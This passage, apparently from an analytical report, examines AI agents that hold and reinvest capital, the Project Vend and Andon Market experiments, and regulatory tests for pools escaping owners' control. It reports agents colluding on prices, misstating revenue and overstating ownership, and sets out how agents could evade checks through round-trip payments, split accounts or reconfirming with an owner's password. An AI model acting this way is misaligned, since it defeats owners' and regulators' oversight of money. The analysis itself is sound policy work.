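Wallet records can't show whether software made those trades, but Yu and colleagues also interviewed core developers of two systems for building such agents, which run on large language models (LLMs). The developers of ElizaOS said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. The team behind Virtuals, where people had launched more than 17,000 agents by September 2025, said that few could carry out advanced trades. These developers had reason to exaggerate what their agents could do, so their doubts are more convincing than a critic's.

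Alpha Arena is a clearer case, because its purpose is to let language models trade with real money and compare the results. The money belongs to the organisers, so there are no token buyers' claims to account for. Yu and colleagues list its assets as $42,400 on 30 November 2025, but without a record of deposits and withdrawals, this balance doesn't show whether the models made or lost money.

Other tests from 2025 found little trading skill. According to Yu and colleagues, one study found that most agents did worse over four months than an investor who bought and held the stocks in the Dow Jones index. Another study tested agents on American stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies and concluded that general intelligence did not carry over to trading. A third found that how developers set up an agent affected its profits more than which model it used. All of these tests used models from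 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of what an agent using a 2026 model could earn.

### What a wallet lets an agent do

Payment systems for agents have made it easier to give software money to spend. One of them, x402, lets a program pay for a web service as part of its request. The program signs an authorisation, another company submits it to the blockchain, and digital dollars move to the seller. No person has to enter a card number or approve the purchase.

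*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the two technologies, argues that a wallet gives an agent automation but not autonomy. Some companies that build these systems claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous because it can then earn, spend and survive by itself. The survey distinguishes two senses of the word. In the first, an AI system is autonomous if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules, and a wallet doesn't make it any better at this. In the second, a program is autonomous if people can't tamper with it or shut it down, but an operator can still switch off the computers that an agent with a wallet runs on.

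Allen and colleagues also point out that an agent doesn't need crypto to make payments, because ordinary banks and brokers let programs use their services too. Robinhood, for example, offers separate accounts for agents. They accept that blockchains make it harder for anyone to block a payment, which matters if a bank might refuse to deal with an agent.

Their reply fits the weak claim that nobody is looking. An agent with a wallet can make payments without a person approving them, so its owner can watch it less closely, but the wallet doesn't stop her from taking back control.

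However, switching off an agent doesn't necessarily get the money back. Spending from a crypto wallet requires its private key, a long secret number. Suppose the woman's agent moved $100,000 into a wallet it had created, and the only copy of the key was on the agent's server. If she wiped the server, the agent would stop reinvesting, but nobody could ever withdraw the $100,000. If she kept her own copy of the key, she could withdraw the money whether or not the agent cooperated. An auditor should therefore ask who holds the key as well as who can stop the agent.

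### The Automaton project's claim

The developers of another project, Automaton, claim that its agents pay for their own computing and fund copies of themselves. This would be full reinvestment, with no owner taking anything out. But an agent can pay its own bills without earning enough to cover them.

Suppose a man sets up an agent and puts $100 in its wallet. The agent spends $3 a day on computing and earns $1 a day from customers, so the money lasts 50 days. In that time the agent buys $150 of computing, all paid for from its own wallet, but only $50 of that money came from customers. The other $100 came from the man.

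The same problem arises when an agent funds a copy of itself. If the agent gives a copy $30 on the tenth day, it has already lost $20, so the $30 comes out of contributed capital and neither agent has reinvested any earnings. By contrast, in Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulation of agents that fund copies, income was ten times what the agents needed to cover their costs.

Testing Automaton's claim would require records of each agent's revenue from outside customers, its computing bills and all its creator's deposits. If revenue exceeded running costs over several months, the agent would be supporting itself. Any money it then spent on copies of itself would be reinvestment, up to the amount of that surplus.

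### How many registered agents work

The number of registered agents is a poor measure of how much money they manage. ERC-8004, a protocol that went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, lets anyone add an AI agent to a public list. An entry can include a payment wallet and a link to a file describing the agent's services. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the 173,473 agents registered by 13 May on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

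Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that named at least one service. That is about 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total. Some of these may not work, because a file can list a service that nobody has ever used. Xiong and colleagues also sorted the agents by how complete their entries were and whether their owners had done anything with them after setup, and classed 0.9% as genuine.

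Many of the other entries are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file, and people had registered nearly half of the agents in batches, the largest containing 182. Descriptions are also unreliable. On BNB Smart Chain, 91% of agents with a usable description were described as trading or offering financial services, but most of those descriptions were copies of one of two standard texts. A researcher who counted these entries would find tens of thousands of trading agents, most of which list no usable service.

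### What the payment records show

The working agents seem to earn very little. Over about 14 weeks, the median agent on Base received $0.70 and the average was $16.74, counting only agents to which Xiong and colleagues could attribute at least one payment. These figures don't subtract computing costs, so the agents' net earnings were lower.

The figures leave out some of each agent's income. Xiong and colleagues counted a payment only if it went directly to a wallet that no other agent had registered. Some customers instead pay through an escrow service, which receives all of these payments at a single shared address and holds the money until the agent finishes the job. The service then pays the agent at another address, which in their data never matched the wallet an agent had registered.

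The figures could also include owners' deposits, because on the blockchain an x402 payment looks exactly like any other authorised transfer of the same digital dollars.

Customers' reports can't replace traced payments as evidence of what agents earn. The protocol lets people post feedback about agents, and 732 entries on Base include a figure for an agent's revenue. These figures average about $1,640, nearly 100 times the average payment that Xiong and colleagues could trace. The two averages may cover different agents, so the gap doesn't prove that the reports are false. But 99.3% of all feedback on Base came without proof of a payment or a link to a completed task, and posting an entry costs a fraction of a cent.

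### Anthropic's office shop

Shops have simpler accounts than crypto treasuries because their profit or loss comes from buying and selling stock. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for paying. The agent, called Claudius, set prices and managed the stock. It had instructions to avoid going bankrupt, but it lost money.

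Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that money-losing weeks became rare after the company switched to newer models, gave the agent better tools and opened shops in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making the agent research costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

These results can't show how an agent reinvests without supervision, because Claudius couldn't make payments and had to ask a person before every purchase. By the definition used here, its money was not agent-managed capital. The shop also had help that an independent business would have to buy. Andon Labs' staff delivered goods and stocked shelves, and people at both companies helped the agent recover from its mistakes. If the shop didn't pay for that work, its profits are overstated.

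Most of Claudius's mistakes gave money away. It offered discounts to anyone who asked persuasively and sold cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, at a loss. Anthropic then put a second agent in charge of Claudius as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the new chief executive approved requests for leniency toward customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects the models behaved this way because they were trained to be helpful. An agent with that habit is more likely to give money away than to keep it from its owner.

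People took back control easily when they needed to. After a member of staff persuaded Claudius that voters had elected a colleague named Mihir as chief executive, the project's overseers reversed the decision. When the agents were about to agree a contract to fix the price of onions for January, an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids this, and the agents cancelled it. The sums were small and the owners were watching closely, so these cases don't show how owners would fare after years of neglecting their agents.

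Claudius's chief executive also kept its own figures, which contained an error. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000 and said $12,287.25 remained. The correct figure was $12,350.80. The $2,649.20 was also revenue, not profit, though someone reading only this message might think the shop was doing well.

### A shop with a lease and employees

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners of Andon Market gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Luna as handling hiring, stock, prices and suppliers while human staff greet customers and fill the shelves. If Luna can place orders without anyone's approval, the $100,000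 is a better example of agent-managed capital than Claudius's fridge.

According to Luna, the store could turn a profit within three months, but its founders thought this unlikely. Luna had already made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large orders the store didn't need. Early press coverage reported total revenue of about $2,000, or 2% of the starting capital, before subtracting rent, wages and the cost of the goods.

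The agent Luna told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market." Luna controls the store from day to day, but the owners provided the money and the lease. Fortune (2026) reports that the store's two full-time workers are formally employed by Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. A researcher who relied on Luna's description would record a business with no human owner, and would then conclude that it made no distributions because it had nobody to pay.

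The workers' contracts also matter for the accounts. If Andon Labs pays the wages from its own bank account, the wages are a hidden contribution, like the AI subscription the translator paid for himself but much larger. Wages of $10,000 a month would exceed the store's starting capital within a year, and counting them would turn a reported annual profit of $30,000 into a loss of $90,000.

Fortune reports that the lead agent at Andon Labs' café advertised for a barista, read applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, says such businesses have no human "decision-makers". That may be true of daily operations, but the people who pay the staff and hold the lease still decide whether the business continues.

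### Simulated vending machines

The most recent results come from simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent has to order stock, set prices, pay daily fees and deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five attempts. Andon Labs, which designed the test, estimates that a good human strategy could reach about $63,000.

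Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August on a related contest in which three newer models ran competing machines and could email one another under false names. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This is 18% of the human estimate, but the comparison is rough because the contest and the standard test have different rules. The models started to coordinate their prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it.

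These balances are simulated money that nobody can spend, and they include whatever the agents had at the start. They also give no evidence about whether agents prefer to keep what they earn, because the test rewards a high balance. If the simulation let an agent send its owner $1,000 during the year, doing so would lower its score by at least $1,000. A developer who used this score to choose between two equally profitable models would pick the one that paid its owner less.

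## Deciding when high retention is a warning

Most pools of capital that keep all their earnings, such as those of young companies and savers with accumulating shares, are under somebody's control. A regulator who treated every high retention ratio as a warning would therefore spend most of her time on pools with nothing wrong.

### How many alarms would be false

Suppose a country has 10,000 agent-run pools and 1% of them have escaped their owners' attention, meaning the owners couldn't say roughly what the pools hold or how to stop the reinvestment. A regulator flags every pool that has kept at least 90% of its earnings over the past three years. This catches 90 of the 100 escaped pools. It also flags 20% of the other 9,900, or 1,980 pools, mostly because their owners want the money reinvested. Only about 4% of the flagged pools have escaped their owners' attention.

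She then adds a condition about attention, flagging a pool only if its owner has also made no spending choice in the past two years. Suppose the two conditions together catch 80% of the escaped pools and wrongly flag 3% of the rest. That gives 80 true alarms and 297 false ones, so about 21% of the alarms are correct.

If each investigation costs $500, the first test costs about $1,035,000, or $11,500 per escaped pool found. The second costs $188,500, or about $2,400 per escaped pool found. The first test finds ten more escaped pools than the second, at an extra cost of about $85,000 for each additional pool.

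The 3% false-alarm rate may be too optimistic. Lowering the rate from 20% to 3% requires the attention condition to clear 85% of the healthy pools that the retention test flagged. But people who leave their earnings to compound often make no decisions for years. Vanguard's savers, for example, seldom trade. A trade isn't a spending choice, but recent spending choices may be rare too. If the condition cleared only half of the healthy pools flagged, 990 false alarms would remain and about 7% of all alarms would be correct.

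The result also depends on how many pools have escaped, which nobody knows. The table shows the results of applying the combined test, with its original error rates, to 10,000 pools.

| Share of pools that have escaped | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 300 | 3% |
| 1% | 80 | 297 | 21% |
| 10% | 800 | 270 | 75% |

The same test would therefore become more useful if escaped pools became more common. While they are rare, an alarm justifies little more than contacting the owner.

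### Four questions to ask about a pool

A fuller test needs four questions.

1. Is retention high? The cut-off here is 90% of earnings over three years.
2. Is the growth mostly earned? A pool that depends on new money has to satisfy whoever provides it, while one that lives on its own earnings does not.
3. Has the owner made a spending choice in the past two years? Deciding to spend nothing counts, if she knew how much she could have taken.
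4. Does the pool pay out when the owner asks?

This example follows three invented pools of capital over the same three years. The first is a 61-year-old saver's pension, held in accumulating shares, from which her plan lets her withdraw money. The second is a growing bicycle-parts company that has raised $6 million from investors. The third is an agent treasury owned by a man who set it up with $1 million and later added $50,000.

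| | Pension | Growing company | Agent treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $42,000 | $2 million | $450,000 |
| New money | $15,000 | $6 million | $50,000 |
| Retention ratio | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of growth from earnings | 74% | 25% | 90% |
| Last spending choice | 11 years ago | This year, when directors voted against a dividend | Four years ago |
| Response to a request for money | Paid $10,000 in four days | Could pay $500,000 within a month if directors approved | Paid $15,000 of $100,000 and had lent out the rest until 2031 |
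| Warning signs | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The saver can withdraw her money within a week, so her pension is less worrying than the treasury, even though a regulator who only added up the warning signs would rate them nearly the same. Her pension supports the weak claim that nobody is looking, and she could fix that by logging in. Only the treasury offers any evidence for the strong claim that an owner can't redirect the money, and even there the cause may just be long loans.

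The fourth question should therefore count for more than the others. It is also the hardest to ask, because a regulator can't order withdrawals from other people's accounts. She could use the first three questions to choose which owners to contact, then invite each one to request a payment. Contacting them would do some good by itself, because a letter about their fund would draw their attention back to it.

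High retention can be acceptable when it reflects a recent choice. The company's directors considered what the $2 million could earn and decided to keep it. They might be wrong, but shareholders can argue with their decision.

### Escaped pools that would pass

One drawback of using the first three questions as a filter is that the fourth is never applied to a pool that looks harmless in its accounts. Suppose the agent treasury earns $150,000 in a year and sends $75,000 to a research foundation. Its reported retention ratio is 50%, but if the same agent controls the foundation's bank account, the true ratio is 100%. An accountant should count money as distributed only when somebody else can spend it without the agent's approval. That is easy to check for one foundation but much harder if the foundation passes the money to a company that lends it to another.

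An agent that records all its reinvestment as costs would also pass, because it reports no earnings. The regulator could look for pools that report no profit for three years while their revenue keeps doubling, but many of these would be ordinary start-ups, which would add to the false alarms.

Small pools of capital can matter in total even when none matters alone. If two million people each have $5,000 in an agent-run account that reinvests by default, no single account is worth investigating, but together they hold $10 billion. If they all use the same agent from the same supplier, a single change to its settings could redirect the whole sum.

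For small pools, the regulator doesn't need to know which ones have escaped. She can test a random sample and correct the result for the test's known errors. If p is the share that has escaped, the share she flags is

0.80 × p + 0.03 × (1 − p), so p = (share flagged − 0.03) / 0.77.

When the test flags 3.77% of pools, p is 1%, even though most of the alarms are false. However, this estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the test flags 3.5% of healthy pools instead of 3%, the same 3.77% would mean that only about 0.35% of pools had escaped. To measure the error rates, she would have to investigate some pools thoroughly, including some that the test had cleared.

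A record of regular payments can also give people false reassurance. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that disempowerment may be hard to recognise until it is too late. He compared people to a turkey that sees each daily meal as proof that the farmer means well, when the farmer is fattening it to eat. Similarly, ten years of monthly $1,000 payments from an agent are evidence only that it will keep paying its owner that amount.

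### Whether the warning would come in time

High retention is an early signal, since an agent that reinvests everything has a retention ratio of 100% from its first profitable year. However, thousands of healthy pools have the same ratio. A refused withdrawal is a far more specific signal, but it usually comes too late, after the agent has already committed the money.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns of the same difficulty in armed forces, where small losses of human control might go unnoticed until people have given up their authority. It suggests that methods like time-series forecasting or long-term studies might detect the change sooner, once researchers have defined it clearly.

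One useful measure to track for a pool of capital is the cost of withdrawing half of it within a month. Suppose this would cost 1% of the sum withdrawn in the first year, 4% in the second and 15% in the third. The owner's money is becoming harder to reach, even though no request has failed and she may not have made one. In the second year, she could tell the agent to make no more long-term loans. This measure would still miss an agent that intended to refuse her, because the estimate depends on the agent selling the assets when she asks.

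The speed of growth also matters. A pool earning 8% a year grows by 26% over the three years that a three-year lookback test covers. If capital doubled every year, as in some forecasts for a fully automated economy, the pool would grow eightfold in that time, and a regulator would need monthly figures.

Governments face a similar choice about when to act. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) applies the Collingridge dilemma to unequal access to AI agents: acting early is difficult because so much is uncertain, but if governments wait, people may already depend on the technology. With retention, the main uncertainty is how many of the pools that keep everything have escaped. Better records would reduce that uncertainty without first restricting agents.

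### How measurement would invite evasion

Once a high retention ratio starts to prompt investigations, agents and the companies that supply them have a reason to report a lower ratio without retaining less. Duvenaud expects people to manipulate the measures that matter most in future disputes over who gets what.

Suppose an agent earns $80,000 and pays $40,000 into its owner's bank account on 30 December. A standing order she set up years ago returns the money on 2 January as a new contribution. The retention ratio for the old year is 50%. The new contribution also makes the pool's growth look less dependent on earnings, so the round trip improves two of the four answers. An accountant could catch it by cancelling out payments that come back within a few months, but the agent could respond by waiting longer before the money returns.

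Other tricks are as simple. If brokers had to report pools above $100,000, an agent could divide $1 million among 11 accounts of about $91,000. If inspectors always asked for 5% of a fund, the agent could keep 5% in cash. If owners had to confirm their instructions on a website, an agent with the owner's password could do it for them. A supplier that charges a percentage of assets has a financial reason to choose settings that pass these checks, so this could happen even if the agent isn't scheming against its owner.

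The companies that deal with agents may not help. *How to Count AIs* gives several reasons why businesses won't reliably verify agents' identities unless the law makes them. Agents may present false credentials, some customers and sellers prefer anonymity, and some businesses would rather not know, because checking costs money and drives customers away. Similarly, a broker that suspects an account's owner died years ago might lose the account by asking.

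Evasion means that the test catches fewer escaped pools and that a smaller share of its alarms are correct. If half of the 80 escaped pools that the combined test would have caught evaded it, there would be 40 true alarms and still 297 false ones, and the share of correct alarms would fall from 21% to 12%. Varying the size and date of test withdrawals would make evasion harder, but large withdrawals made only to test an agent cost the owner money.

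### Responses and what they cost

The first possibility is to make owners reconfirm their instructions. Owners would probably accept a notice that reads "Continue?" as automatically as employees accepted the retirement defaults that Madrian and Shea studied. A better notice would show the woman that her fund earned $80,000 this year and have a blank where she fills in how much of it she wants. The timing could depend on the fund's growth. If a notice were sent each time the fund grew by 25%, she would get one about every three years at an annual return of 8%. If the fund doubled every year, she would get one every four months and might soon stop reading them.

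Default payouts would take effect even if she never read anything. Suppose the law required agents to send owners half of all earnings unless the owners opted out. If her fund started with $1 million and earned 8% a year, it would hold $3.2 million after 30 years, and she would have received $2.2 million. Full reinvestment would have given her $10.1 million. If the payments went to a bank account that paid no interest and she never noticed them, the rule would have cost her about $4.6 million. Default payouts would therefore do the most financial harm to inattentive owners, the people they were meant to protect.

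An agent's authority could also expire. *How to Count AIs* proposes a public registry that records what each agent may do, including its spending limit and the date its authority ends. A bank would check the registry and reject any purchase after that date. But expiry doesn't cancel contracts the agent has already signed. An agent could make a ten-year loan on its last day, so the registry should also limit the length of commitments. The agent would also need permission to keep paying bills after the date, or a business could collapse because its owner was in hospital and couldn't renew the agent's authority.

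Rules of this kind have to exist before the agent starts trading. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Virtual Agent Economies* that people often can't supervise autonomous systems in real time, because the systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant. To stop a crash among agents from spreading to everyone else, they consider giving agents their own currencies, which could be exchanged for ordinary money only under regulation and perhaps human oversight. Such an exchange could also make distributions easy to count, since an owner would have to convert the money before spending it at an ordinary shop. But the conversion limits meant to protect the human economy would also delay her withdrawals, which would make the strong claim more likely to come true.

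A tax could apply only to earnings that an agent kept without a recent decision by the owner. At 20%, the rate of the American accumulated earnings tax, the woman would owe $16,000 on $80,000, and her fund's growth would fall from 8% to 6.4%. She could avoid the tax by answering one question. But the tax would encourage agents to record reinvestment as an expense, and it would penalise people who were too ill to answer.

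The mildest response is to require reporting. Brokers already record deposits, withdrawals and gains, and could add the date each owner last made a spending decision. This would show regulators how common neglect is without restricting anyone. The main risks are to privacy and security, because a list of large accounts that nobody checks would be very useful to thieves.

In the false-alarm calculation, the combined test flags 377 owners, 297 of whom have done nothing wrong. A mistaken letter takes an owner a few minutes to deal with, while a mistaken tax bill could cost her $16,000. With a test this inaccurate, reporting and reconfirmation are easier to justify than taxes or compulsory payouts.

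### Companies run by AI

The registry is part of a proposal for a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its owners would have to identify themselves when they set it up, and a sale would take effect only once they had recorded it publicly.

An A-corp would act through a secure digital key. The owner would give the key to an AI manager, which could issue more limited permissions to other AI systems, such as permission to make purchases of up to $100. The law would treat anything done with a valid permission as the A-corp's act, so nobody would have to work out which copy of an agent placed an order. *How to Count AIs* favours eventually requiring A-corps for AI agents that take public-facing actions, and making businesses check their credentials.

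This would solve some of the measurement problems. The registry would record who owns each A-corp. A regulator could also add together all of one person's A-corps, so splitting a fund into 11 parts would no longer hide it.

However, the proposal relies on A-corps having wealth. The threat of losing money and computing power in court is meant to give an AI system a reason to obey the law. *How to Count AIs* also expects badly run A-corps to squander their resources and disappear, while carefully managed ones survive. Compulsory payouts would weaken this mechanism. With limited liability, a person injured by an A-corp can usually recover only what the A-corp holds, so an A-corp that sent every dollar to its owner would have little to lose in court and could pay little to anyone it injured.

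One objection to A-corps is that they would accumulate resources until AI systems controlled much of the economy. *How to Count AIs* replies that without A-corps, the profits from automating human work may well go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps' assets and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. Such taxes might also do less damage than taxes on people, because people may work less when the state takes more of their pay, while AI systems may have no preference for leisure.

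The reply to other kinds of disempowerment is that people would still vote, and could ban AI from critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only after it had proved trustworthy. Owners could also take all the assets as dividends and close the A-corp down. The owner of a successful A-corp might instead pay its AI managers a salary, meaning permission to use some of the assets for their own goals. An accountant would record that salary as a cost, though an AI system would still control the money.

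The tax reply is convincing as long as governments are willing and able to collect the tax. The political reply assumes that democratic control would survive the loss of people's economic importance, which Kulveit and colleagues dispute. They argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits, and no longer in need of its citizens' work, has little incentive to represent them. Citizens might then keep voting but have less influence. Rules about ownership can't settle this disagreement, but the A-corp would still make the accumulation visible, which would help voters who wanted to limit it.

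### The gradual disempowerment index

Some of the researchers who raised this concern want to track it with a Gradual Disempowerment Index, and Duvenaud described the plans in an interview recorded in August 2025. Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus and is another of Kulveit's co-authors, was working on the index with Kulveit and others. According to a summary of the episode, the index is meant to track how much agency people are losing. The group wanted concrete questions that would let experts and skilled forecasters put numbers on their disagreements without having to write a paper each time.

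Metaculus already builds indexes this way. Its Democracy Threat Index combines forecasts on many questions about American democracy. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* explains that the site takes the median of people's estimates for each question and gives recent estimates more weight. In early July 2026, the three indexes Metaculus listed covered American democracy, the spread of AI and readiness for advanced AI in 2030, but not disempowerment.

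The delay may be because the questions are hard to write. Duvenaud said that one would have to define what a group of people wants and show that they can't get it. He had suggested counting sexually transmitted infections, because a sharp fall might mean that people had withdrawn into virtual worlds. But it might equally mean that doctors had found better treatments. A rise in retention is similarly ambiguous, since it could come from neglected accounts or better investments.

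None of the measures Duvenaud described includes retained capital. The closest was the share of GDP that goes to humans, but he doubted it would work because combinations of people and AI systems might claim to count as human.

Related measures also leave it out. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues work towards a measure of how much power different groups have to shape AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's everyday use of language models, for example when someone acts on a distorted view of reality. Sharp and colleagues call for better data on agents and suggest comparing the use of agents across income groups and the performance of free and paid versions.

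*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for one person who takes advice from an AI system:

disempowerment = what she could have achieved alone − what she can expect to achieve with the adviser

Both amounts use the goals she had at the start. A similar subtraction could apply to a fund. If the woman's account shows $1 million but she could raise only $700,000 within a month, the gap is $300,000. Adding up these gaps across many funds would show how much money owners can't readily reach, which retention ratios don't measure.

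Even that total would describe only the present. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human agency from 0 to 1 and notes that a low score shows limited influence at one time. Permanent disempowerment also requires that people have no realistic way to regain their influence. Owners who can't access $300,000 this month may get it back when the loans mature.

Forecasters could be asked what share of the money in agent-run brokerage accounts at the end of 2028 will belong to owners who have made no spending choice in two years. They could answer this simple question about retained capital now, but nobody could score their answers until brokers published the figure.
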